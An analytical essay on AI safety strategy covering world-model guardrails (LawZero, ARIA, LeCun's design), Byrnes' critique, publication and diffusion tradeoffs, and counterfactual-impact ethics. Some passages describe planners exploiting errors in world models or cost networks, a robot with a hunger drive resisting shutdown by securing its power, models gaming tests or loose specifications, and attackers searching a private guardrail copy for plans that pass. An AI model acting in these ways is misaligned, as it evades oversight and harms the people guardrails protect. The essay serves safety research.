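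LeCun also wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes this as a basis for curiosity, since a system that is unsure what an action will do can try it and learn. A guardrail needs the same ability so that it can stop an agent from trying such actions. Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, reports that prototypes from LeCun's company, AMI Labs, can recognise an impossible event in a video, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. But noticing something strange after it happens is easier than knowing in advance that a prediction can't be trusted.

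Planners that exploit errors in their world model often make a robot fail at its task, so this problem is more familiar in industry. Companies have less reason to look for errors that let the robot succeed while harming someone else. They also have to decide what happens after a guardrail blocks a plan. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. If an agent can submit 100 different versions of a harmful plan and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but it would also hinder agents that are revising a plan to make it safer.

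Companies have gone furthest in writing formal specifications of harm where the harm is a collision. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, published a formula for the distance a car should keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at u. The formula gives the safe distance when the front car may brake as hard as B, while the rear car takes ρ seconds to react, accelerates at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, that distance is about 40 metres. A computer can check this rule many times a second. Mobileye had commercial reasons to write it, since regulators and customers want to know what "safe" means. Nobody has a comparable formula for an assistant that negotiates contracts or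 handles email.

The evidence of neglect is clearest for testing. Stanford HAI concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use. VBench, an early benchmark for generated video, measures how good and smooth the video looks. Newer benchmarks test whether objects obey physics, or whether a model is useful for training robots. A model can still score well but simulate physics poorly or fail when conditions change.

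To be 95% confident that a robot hurts somebody less than once in a million pushes, engineers would need about three million pushes without an injury. Simulation is often the only practical way to run so many trials, but the most useful simulator usually belongs to the company selling the robot. A public agency may therefore have to rely on that company's simulator to judge whether the robot is safe.

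### The commercial reasons to fix them

Robotaxi companies have little need for safety researchers to tell them to model unusual collisions, because they have already seen how much a wrong model of the world can damage a business. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

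Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent harms that are immediate, easy to see and easy to trace to their products. A safety group that works on predicting collisions will therefore probably duplicate much of what companies already do. It could make more difference by working on harms that are slow, spread over many people or hard to attribute, such as an assistant gradually making its users dependent on it. These harms are also harder to specify and test for, so progress on these neglected problems tends to be slowest.

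### Getting companies to use the answer

A working demonstration can change an industry quickly, as one did in speech recognition. LawZero has no trained Scientist AI yet and plans its first products for 2027. To have that effect, it would probably have to show that its guardrail catches harmful actions that a company's own monitor misses, without raising more false alarms. Safeguarded AI is further along on verified software, but the most impressive example, the proof about zlib, came from the developers of Lean. The programme's eight cybersecurity projects may produce their own demonstrations.

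People who can't afford to train a large model can use benchmarks to influence those who can. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper with Dalrymple, also co-wrote the 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 software specifications. Companies can use it to measure how well their models write verified code, though they might well have worked on verified code anyway. Neither LawZero nor Safeguarded AI seems to have produced a benchmark that companies use for world models.

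A safety group could make a benchmark by asking a planner to find a thousand plans that a world model rates as safe, running them in a trusted simulator and counting those that cause harm. A company that trained its model to do better on this benchmark would be working on the guardrail's central problem. The training would also improve the company's planner, so the benchmark would be dual use.

Regulation can bring a technology to companies that would otherwise ignore it. LeCun tells Manyika that automatic emergency braking based on neural networks became mandatory in Europe and cut frontal collisions by 40%, though the study he cites concerns low-speed braking and rear-end crashes. European law requires automatic braking but not neural networks, and it came after carmakers had working systems. A law requiring guardrails would probably also have to wait until a working guardrail exists. ARIA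 no longer expects a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, and no major jurisdiction requires anything like the Scientist AI.

Safety researchers have a more immediate chance to influence tests. Stanford HAI wants the US standards agency, NIST, to develop shared evaluation methods, and wants people independent of the developer to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. A safety group with a good way of finding rare failures could contribute to this work before it finishes its own guardrail.

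Researchers can also change a company's direction from the inside, as Geoffrey Irving did when he moved to DeepMind and led the work on Sparrow. Both programmes are training people who might do this, but neither seems to have published figures on where their trainees go afterwards.

A component is probably the easiest design for a company to adopt, because the company can keep its own agent and add the component around it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's system as one that would monitor, evaluate and block the models a customer already runs. Safeguarded AI's toolkit could likewise fit into ordinary software development. No leading AI company has yet announced that it uses either in a major product. Nvidia's donation of computing to LawZero shows interest, but it doesn't commit Nvidia to using the result.

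### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

LeCun thinks his design would make AI safer, and he has over a billion dollars to build it. AMI Labs lists being "controllable and safe" among the defining features of its systems. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he aims to build systems that are safe by design instead of through fine-tuning.

The argument depends on how such a system chooses what to do. Like the planner that Meta built on V-JEPA 2, it tries out plans in a world model, but it picks the one with the lowest value of

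total cost = task cost + guardrail costs.

Developers teach a language model to behave well partly by training it on examples, but the examples can't cover every question people will ask. In LeCun's design, the planner applies the same penalties to every plan, even in situations that never came up in training. If an engineer adds a penalty for broken cups, a robot can start pushing cups gently without retraining.

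In a 2025 post, LeCun proposed building objectives and guardrails into an AI system's architecture (quoted in TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*). He described submission to humans and empathy as the most important guardrails, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

### Byrnes asks what goes in the cost function

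Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give brain-like AI safe motives, replied to LeCun's 2022 paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He accepts that the design might lead to safe AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost module, which computes the basic costs. LeCun suggests costs for pain and hunger, and rewards for curiosity and for seeing people happy, but he doesn't give code for any of them.

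Byrnes thinks some of these suggestions would make an AI harder to control. A robot built to avoid hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing hunger and pain wouldn't solve this, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from shutting it down. The system may also need curiosity to learn.

The paper says very little about how to produce empathy, so Byrnes had to guess. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate whether the people near it are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them endless heroin might score very well, since they would seem happy and grateful. The robot might also edit a film of happy people until some odd texture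 in the image produced an even higher score.

In both examples, the planner finds a case that the network gets wrong. The critic, another trained network in LeCun's design, can make similar errors when it estimates a plan's long-term cost. A more inventive planner can search further for such errors. So LeCun's design depends on solving a problem that guardrails also have.

One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal codes instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the errors, but people would have to label codes they can't easily read, and the codes would keep changing as the world model learned while the cost module stayed fixed. Another commenter suggested training networks to translate the codes into text and letting the high-level parts of the world model change very little over any five-year period. The slow change would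 give people time to check those parts, but a company with competitors is unlikely to accept that limit. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes further changes to LeCun's design.

Byrnes does see one advantage in designs like LeCun's. Developers know where the world model and the critic are and what each is for, which gives them more ways to intervene even if nobody can interpret either one. A commenter doubted that the two functions would stay separate, since the critic might learn some planning and the world model might absorb some of the system's values.

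LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes publicly. In July 2026 Byrnes wrote *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which names AMI Labs among those trying to build general AI in "the maximally terrifying way". He leaves out language models because he thinks they still choose their actions mostly by imitating people. He also says that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably makes them more ruthless, so the difference between them and these other systems may shrink as companies do more of it.

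LeCun's argument is convincing for a robot with a narrow job, because engineers can write down most of what it must avoid, as Mobileye did for following distance. Byrnes has the better argument for a general agent, because even though an explicit objective is easier to inspect and change than one hidden in a network, engineers still have to work out what that objective should be.

This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to steer the industry toward safer designs. If a safety group had persuaded companies in 2022 to abandon language models for LeCun's design, LeCun would probably say the group had made AI safer, and Byrnes would probably say it had made AI more dangerous. Researchers are more likely to improve safety by working on how to specify harm, and on scores that stay accurate when a planner searches for errors in them, because this work would help with either design.

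### Will companies keep the guardrail?

One objection is that companies will take the useful predictor, turn it into a planner and discard the restrictions. Byrnes expects this to happen to one commonly suggested restriction, a penalty for plans that differ too much from the training data. The penalty would stop the planner from exploiting many of its model's errors, but it would also block the new ideas that developers wanted from the planner. He predicts that developers would keep lowering the penalty until the planner could exploit those errors again.

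How easily a company can discard a restriction depends on whether it is in the predictor or in the code around it. LawZero's scaffold is ordinary code, so anyone with the predictor could quickly replace it. Consequence-invariant training changes the predictor itself, so its effects would remain unless the company trained the predictor further. A company that wanted an agent might do that, by rewarding the predictor for results.

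Still, companies sometimes accept safety restrictions that raise their costs. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that check users' questions to its chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computing costs by about 24%. Anthropic began using similar filters with Claude Opus 4 that May. This is good evidence that a company will accept such restrictions, though Anthropic developed the filters itself and cares more about safety than many companies do. The filters also check text about weapons, which is easier than predicting the consequences of an agent's actions.

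Whether a less safety-minded company keeps a guardrail probably depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. Suppose an AI agent makes payments for customers, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and loses $5,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per payment, so a guardrail that stops 80% of these losses saves 40 cents. If the guardrail costs 1 cent in computing and 4 cents in delays to legitimate payments, it is well worth having. But if the company has to cover only a tenth of the losses, the guardrail saves it 4 cents and costs it 5, so the company has a reason to switch it off.

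## Does publishing safety-motivated work spread techniques faster?

Companies can't adopt a guardrail without access to it, so a safety group that wants its work used has a good reason to publish. But publishing also gives the guardrail's predictor to people who would use it without the guardrail.

Publishing can speed up the spread of a technique, or its diffusion, without speeding up its discovery. Suppose a company finds a better way to train predictors in January and keeps it secret, and a safety group finds the same method in June and publishes it. The group hasn't made the discovery happen any earlier, but every other company can now use the method. A competitor that would have needed two more years to find it could get it almost two years sooner.

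### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, examined how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta matched GPT-3 after 23 months with OPT-175B, which outside researchers could apply to download.

Cottier found that different groups lacked different things. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. They learned both from GPT-3. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it secret, nobody else would have discovered either for about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

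Smaller groups could read the same papers but couldn't afford the computing. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, and that the computing for Meta's copy cost $6 million. Better chips explain part of the drop, and published methods and software also helped. After computing, the biggest obstacle was finding people who had trained large models before.

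Technical details mattered less, and mostly to groups with few staff. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month on one model by copying the training settings OpenAI published for GPT-3. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, datasets and smaller models help others reproduce a large model that its developer never released.

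OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back Gopher's for about nine. Cottier thinks both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't calculate by how much. He warns that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low. All his cases are language models from the same few years.

### Open models are now months behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now follow the leading models much more closely. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed ones on each day from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December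 the best open model was 93 days behind and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models are 6–7 months behind in hacking and about seven months behind on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

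These lags are short, given that the leading companies now publish little about their training and have far more computing power than the developers behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). So techniques must spread in ways other than publication, or other groups must find them independently. Engineers change jobs, developers train on a stronger model's answers, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to reproduce it.

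If a leading company already uses a technique, a safety group that publishes it probably gets it to open developers less than a year sooner than they would otherwise have it. This estimate is rough, because the studies measure overall ability and a company could keep one technique secret for much longer. Nobody seems to have measured how far open developers lag behind leading companies on world models.

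### When publication helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. The answer depends on who would have had the knowledge anyway, who is able to use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a fix that reaches everyone at risk. They deliberately leave out the chance that another researcher will publish the same thing, and suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they want the whole field to make.

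The people who gain most are those who can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the researchers release. Here is an invented example, showing how long each group would take to get a working copy of a new predictor:

| Group | If nobody publishes | With a paper | With a paper and trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
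| Leading company | Has it already | Has it already | Has it already |
| Well-funded startup | 8 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Small group that can't afford training | 24 months | 24 months | 1 month |

The paper saves the startup five months but doesn't save the small group any time. The weights save the small group 23 months. Weights make such a difference to people without much money because running a model costs far less than training one. By Cottier's figures, the final training run of Meta's model cost about $1.7 million, while running a similar open model for a day, long enough to write 150 million words, cost $240.

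Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the developer has had time to prepare a patch. Developers can usually write one within weeks and send it to every user automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks. They think AI misuse is often more like the lock case, because it exploits habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know.

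Even the comparison with software flaws is now less reassuring. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

For a guardrail, the balance between benefit and harm depends on what the group publishes. A paper on how to build one mainly helps companies whose carelessness makes their agents dangerous, and those companies can add the guardrail to their own products. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends their framework to careless users in much the same way.

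Releasing the guardrail's trained weights is riskier. Someone with a private copy can test a million versions of a harmful plan and submit only one that passes, so limiting the number of attempts no longer helps. Researchers found a similar problem with Grover, a fake news generator they built in 2019 to study the threat. When they discarded the articles their own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make a detector freely available.

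### What anyone can already download

Much of industry's work on world models is already public. NVIDIA lets anyone download and adapt Cosmos 3, which comes in three sizes of up to 64 billion parameters, and has released datasets with it. NVIDIA argues that a general model has not been trained on data from a particular company's robot, so the company needs the weights to retrain the model. Meta released V-JEPA 2's weights in 2025, and AMI Labs has promised to publish its research.

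On 11 November 2026 the video company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a model that predicts video and a robot's actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says developers can use the model commercially and get the code to run and fine-tune it. Praxis-1 succeeded 46.2% of the time on an Nvidia benchmark of robot tasks, compared with 36.8% for the middle-sized Cosmos 3 model.

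Techniques also seem to be spreading from open video models to robotics. Alibaba released Wan as an open video generator, and robotics developers have since built on it. Dexmal's *DW05* (2026), a robot world model, uses Wan as its backbone and comes with training code. GigaAI's *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* needs components from Wan to run. Anyone who improves an open video model may therefore help robot makers without intending to.

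Simulators that a user can explore are less open. People can use Genie 4 through a Google subscription but can't download it. Runway also restricts its newest explorable simulator more than its other products, offering it only as a research preview (Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026)). *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* reports that Runway didn't disclose the size or training data of the earlier GWM-1 models.

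Developers share training data less than any other part of a release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

We can use this to judge what a safety group's publication would add. Robot makers could already download Cosmos 3, so Praxis-1 improved on what they had by nine percentage points on the benchmark. A safety group that published a slightly better robot simulator would probably add less, and a company might release a better one within months. An open model as good as Genie 4 would add much more, but a safety group probably couldn't afford to train one.

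LawZero has more to give away. If it finishes its dataset of rewritten statements, which gives a source for every claim, it will have data that takes a lot of work to produce and that companies seldom share. A trained Scientist AI would be even more valuable, especially to someone who wants a planner but can't afford to train one.

But evidence that the method works would affect the leading companies most. Before GPT-3 came out, they had everything they needed to build a similar model except a reason to do it. If LawZero showed that its predictor was more capable than an ordinary language model, those companies could start building their own the same week, even if LawZero kept all its code secret. LawZero can't avoid this by withholding its results, because companies need to see the same evidence before they will adopt its guardrail.

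### ARIA's toolkit as training material

ARIA plans to release Safeguarded AI's proof toolkit as open source, and hopes that leading AI companies will train their models on it. The training could work like this:

1. The toolkit supplies a task, such as writing part of a firewall that never lets an unauthorised connection through.
2. The AI model writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification.
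3. A small trusted program checks the proof.
4. Training rewards the model if the proof passes.

Nobody has to read the answers, so a company can repeat this millions of times.

Dalrymple called this plan a "win-win" in his ARIA interview. If the next models are better at writing proofs with the toolkit, the toolkit becomes more useful as soon as those models come out. He also argued that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. A model could write a sorting program that passes twenty tests by storing the twenty answers, but it couldn't prove that the program sorts every list.

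A model can still exploit a careless specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programme is also funding tools to help people find such gaps, but a company could train on the tasks without using those tools.

In its 2026 thesis, ARIA gives other reasons for openness. It wants outsiders to examine the toolkit, reuse it and connect it to their own systems, and it notes that a proof is of little use unless other people are willing to rely on it. A regulator is more likely to accept a company's proof if the regulator's own staff can inspect and run the checker, so openness is more valuable for a proof checker than for most software.

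The case against the plan is that it directly helps companies build more capable AI. They already improve their models by training them on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and good new problems of this kind are scarce. A model that learns to construct long proofs might also get better at planning or at finding flaws in software. If so, ARIA would speed up several leading companies at once, and the effect could be much larger than the programme's share of research spending suggests.

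Attackers could also use the toolkit to practise. If it contained a detailed model of an electricity grid and a specification that the grid must stay stable, somebody could replace the specification with one that requires a blackout, and the checker would verify plans for causing one just as reliably. ARIA once wanted the programme's machine-learning team to keep most of its inventions secret to prevent misuse. Under the new plan, companies would develop similar abilities, and ARIA would have no control over who could use them.

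The toolkit will probably make little difference to AI's ability to write proofs about mathematics and ordinary code. The proof language Lean is free, and ARIA's thesis cites published work by Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on training AI to write formal proofs. The toolkit could matter more for systems that combine software, physical machinery and chance, because companies have fewer checkable tasks of that kind. The programme also most needs better AI for those systems, so the tasks that would help it most are the same ones that could advance capabilities elsewhere.

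ARIA could still avoid some of the risk by publishing the languages and the checker while restricting detailed models of real infrastructure. An attacker gains much more from an accurate model of a particular grid than from a language for describing grids in general. ARIA's policy allows this split, since the toolkit is open by default but projects that apply it may keep sensitive or commercial parts private.

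### Choosing how to publish

A safety group doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

| Choice | What it delays | What it costs | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | No loss of scrutiny or adoption, but nobody can take it back | Dexmal, for DW05; ARIA plans it for the toolkit |
| Theory without code or weights | Small groups, by weeks or much longer; leading companies very little | Outsiders can check the reasoning but can't test the system | LawZero, so far |
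| Staged release | Everyone outside the early stages, until the next one | Only chosen testers can find faults early, and wider adoption waits | OpenAI, for GPT-2; Runway, for Praxis-1 |
| Sharing with selected parties | Everyone else, until a leak or an independent discovery | Fewer independent checks, and the owner has to decide whom to trust | Meta, for OPT-175B; Grover's developers, for several months |

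LawZero's position partly reflects timing, since it has no trained Scientist AI to withhold. Others can now criticize its mathematics, including the assumptions behind its safety bound. Keeping the theory secret would have prevented that scrutiny, and would have delayed companies only if they were about to take an interest in it.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows how a delay can fail. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the largest version until November, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Before then, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this kind of argument by saying that less capable attackers matter too, because many people who could misuse a downloaded model couldn't have rebuilt it.

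Runway's delay was shorter and had a different purpose. The company gave Praxis-1 to a few robot companies in September, two months before the public release, and said the tests were meant "to ensure both efficacy and safety" (Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026)). Two months may be long enough to find faults, such as a robot dropping things. It is probably too short for anyone to prepare a defence against misuse, and without that preparation the delay would only postpone the harm.

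Delaying publication also stops working once somebody else finds the same result. Cottier estimates that this would have taken about six months for GPT-3. It could take years for LawZero's training method, since hardly anyone else is looking for it. Keeping the method secret would therefore be unusually effective, but also unusually harmful, because no other group would be offering companies the same protection in the meantime.

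The most promising way to release the trained predictor is probably to let people use it without giving them a copy. Rethink Priorities calls this structured access and generally favours it for the most advanced systems when they have good uses in research or business. A company would send LawZero a proposed action and receive a probability of harm. LawZero could limit repeated attempts and cut off a customer who seemed to be using the predictor to plan an attack.

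This would not suit some of the customers who most need a guardrail. A hospital might not want to send patient records to LawZero, and a robot can't wait for a distant server before every action. Outside researchers would also find it harder to look for hidden faults without the weights. LawZero could give copies to a few customers and independent testers under contract, but each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

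## Is "someone else would do it anyway" a good reason to go ahead?

Low counterfactual impact is a weaker reason than it looks, both for going ahead with harmful research and for dismissing useful research. If a safety group's world model would bring dangerous agents forward by only half a day, the group might conclude that it is free to go ahead because companies would have done the harm anyway. A donor who sees a similarly small figure for the benefits might conclude that the work is pointless. Philosophers and career advisers have argued about both kinds of reasoning for decades.

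### Asking the people at risk

MacAskill (2014), a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, makes the strongest case for going ahead. He imagines Sophie becoming an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can donate more. The job is competitive, so if she turned it down, somebody else would take it and probably cause at least as much pollution. Nobody is worse off if she takes it, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people, whom the pollution hurts most, would all ask her to take the job if they knew the facts. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

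The same argument works for a guardrail. If companies will build dangerous agents on the same date whatever the safety group does, and only the group will build a guardrail, the people at risk have good reason to want the group to go ahead.

The argument is strongest when nobody ends up worse off, but MacAskill accepts that someone often does. A trader who speculates on wheat may do no more harm than the person she replaced, but her trades will hurt different people. He thinks her job can still be justified if the harm is a side effect and the good she does is much greater. Doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough, and he doesn't think it would be right to bomb a factory if this killed 100 civilians and saved 101.

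Publishing research is more like the trader's job than the engineer's, because it can change who has a dangerous agent, and so who gets hurt, even if it doesn't change when the first one appears.

### Harm that is replaceable and good that isn't

MacAskill's argument also requires that the good would not have happened anyway. He assumes that if a charity worker or a petrochemical engineer turned down the job, someone else would do the same good or harm, but he makes an exception for donations. 80,000 Hours explains the exception by pointing out that few people give away 30% of their income, so whoever took the donor's job instead probably wouldn't.

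The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a reply to MacAskill, suggests why people may accept this reasoning too easily. Donors can count the lives they save and feel wholly responsible for them, but the harm their industry does is harder to measure, and they share responsibility for it with everyone else who works in it.

Yoshua Bengio makes a similar exception in his case for LawZero. He assumes that others would create dangerous agents anyway but would not build the guardrail. This is harder to defend than MacAskill's exception because the harm and the good would come from the same predictor. If nobody else would build the predictor for years, then without LawZero nobody could turn it into a planner during that time. LawZero can say that harm would happen anyway only if the planner would add little to companies' existing agents, which is unlikely if the predictor is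 as capable as Bengio hopes.

The defence of RLHF has a similar weakness. If companies would have developed it once it mattered commercially, they would also have produced most of its safety benefits. Some critics of safety research could make the reverse mistake by saying that LawZero is irrelevant to safety because industry invests billions, while still blaming it for speeding up agents.

### Two fatal shots

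In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a murder in which X and Y shoot the victim at the same time, and either shot alone would have been fatal. X and Y can each truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

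Parfit defines the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In one of his variations, X tricks the victim into drinking poison, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. If Y would have done this even without the poison, X and Y share the blame. But if Y acts only because the victim is already dying and this is the way to save someone else's life, X alone is responsible and Y acts rightly.

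Whether a safety group shares responsibility for dangerous agents therefore depends partly on what it would do if the companies stopped. This counts in LawZero's favor, since its main justification for proposing guardrails is that others are going ahead with agents. Its idea of using the Scientist AI to help build superintelligence is harder to excuse this way, unless LawZero would drop the idea if everyone else stopped.

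Two companies might use the same defence, each saying it builds dangerous agents only because the other does. If both mean it, neither is as replaceable as it claims, because if either stopped, the other would have no reason to continue and the race would end.

The Oxford reply also objects that replaceability has no moral limit, since it could justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb if someone equally qualified were willing to do it. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers that a hit man directly violates somebody's rights, whereas a law-abiding banker at most contributes to harm indirectly. On this view, replaceability can matter for the banker without excusing the hit man. 80,000 Hours also says it would be wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man was about to do so.

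Ethically, research on world models is closer to banking than to murder, though not by a wide margin. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* suggests that when serious harm is a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may be enough to justify it. When the harm is a means to the benefit, it suggests a factor of around 100. The danger from a guardrail's predictor is a side effect, so the lower figure seems to apply. But 80,000 Hours also considers whether the people at risk have consented, and nobody has asked the public to consent to this risk.

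### Dividing the credit

In the two-shot murder, each killer's counterfactual impact is zero, even though together they killed someone. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposes measuring impact instead with a method from game theory that divides what a group achieves among its members. We imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average each member's contribution over every possible order.

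Suppose two research groups could work on a technique worth 100. If either group can produce it alone, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each group adds 50 on average across the two possible orders. The average is also 50 if the technique needs both groups, because the first to join then adds nothing and the second adds 100.

| | Counterfactual impact of each group | Shapley value of each group |
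|---|---|---|
| Either group can produce it alone | 0 | 50 |
| It needs both groups | 100 | 50 |

The technique is worth 100 in both cases, but the counterfactual impacts add up to 0 in one and 200 in the other. The Shapley values always add up to 100. In Sempere's historical example, Newton and Leibniz each had a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have invented calculus anyway, but each has a Shapley value of half the value of calculus.

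Sempere also applies the method to harm. He imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2 and release it, causing a total of 10 million units of damage, all of which would have occurred if only one of them had done it. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, but each person's Shapley value is −1 million. On this measure, the Brown students who copied GPT-2 couldn't have excused themselves by saying that others would soon do the same. David Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation.

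It is a poor guide to whether to take part, though. If one group drops out, the world loses nothing in the first row of the table and everything in the second, yet the Shapley value is 50 in both. Parfit had already raised this problem for a simpler method, which gives everyone an equal share of the total:

- A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four are ready to go. A fifth could join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Joining gives the fifth person a share of 20 lives, which beats ten, but then ten people die needlessly.
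- This time only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 others elsewhere. Joining gives that person a share of only 25 lives, so they leave, and a hundred people die.

Counterfactual impact gives the right answer both times. Joining saves nobody in the first case and a hundred people in the second.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that people who have already committed should count as part of the circumstances, not as members of the group. That avoids the mistake about the miners. But as Sempere notes, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact when only one person is left to decide, so in such cases the reply amounts to using counterfactual impact.

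Shapley values are also hard to calculate. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept them in principle for tasks that need several contributors, such as moving a rock too heavy for one farmer, but say the method needs far more information than anyone has about aid projects. For ten research groups, somebody would have to estimate what each of 1,023 combinations could achieve. The result also depends on how we divide contributors into groups. If a safety group and a company could each produce a technique alone, each gets half the credit. If we count the company as three teams that could each have produced it alone, the safety group's share falls to a quarter.

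A group that knows what others will do should therefore decide by counterfactual impact. Shapley values make more sense for dividing credit or blame after the fact, as a prize committee, a court or a funder reviewing past work has to do. A prize committee that used counterfactual impact would give Newton and Leibniz no credit for calculus, because each invented it without the other.

### When several groups reason alike

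Things are different if the groups haven't decided yet. Suppose three safety groups could each try to build a guardrail worth 100. Each attempt costs 20 and has an independent 50% chance of success.

| Groups that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 35 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 |

If each group assumes that the other two will try, it expects to add only 12.5, which is less than the cost, so all three stay out and nobody builds the guardrail. If they use Shapley values instead, each group's share of the expected benefit is about 29, so all three go ahead, which is one more than is optimal. The obvious solution is for the groups to talk and agree that two will try.

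The groups misjudged their counterfactual impact because each predicted that the others would go ahead, when the others were deciding against it by the same reasoning. The mistake was in that prediction, not in using counterfactual impact as the measure. The assumption that someone else would do it anyway is least reliable when the others are likely to be thinking the same thing.

This also applies to harm. If a hundred groups each bring dangerous agents forward by half a day, together they bring them forward by about seven weeks. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that worsens the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they leave the victims in agony, yet each torturer can say that their own button made no difference.

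Safety researchers often read the same arguments and apply to the same funders, so they will tend to make similar choices. A funder considering a dual-use project should therefore ask what would happen if every group that could say "someone else would do it anyway" went ahead. This reasoning doesn't extend to every developer, though. Parfit says people ought to consider what they could do together if they could persuade the others to join in. LawZero might persuade other safety groups to hold back a method, but probably not Google.

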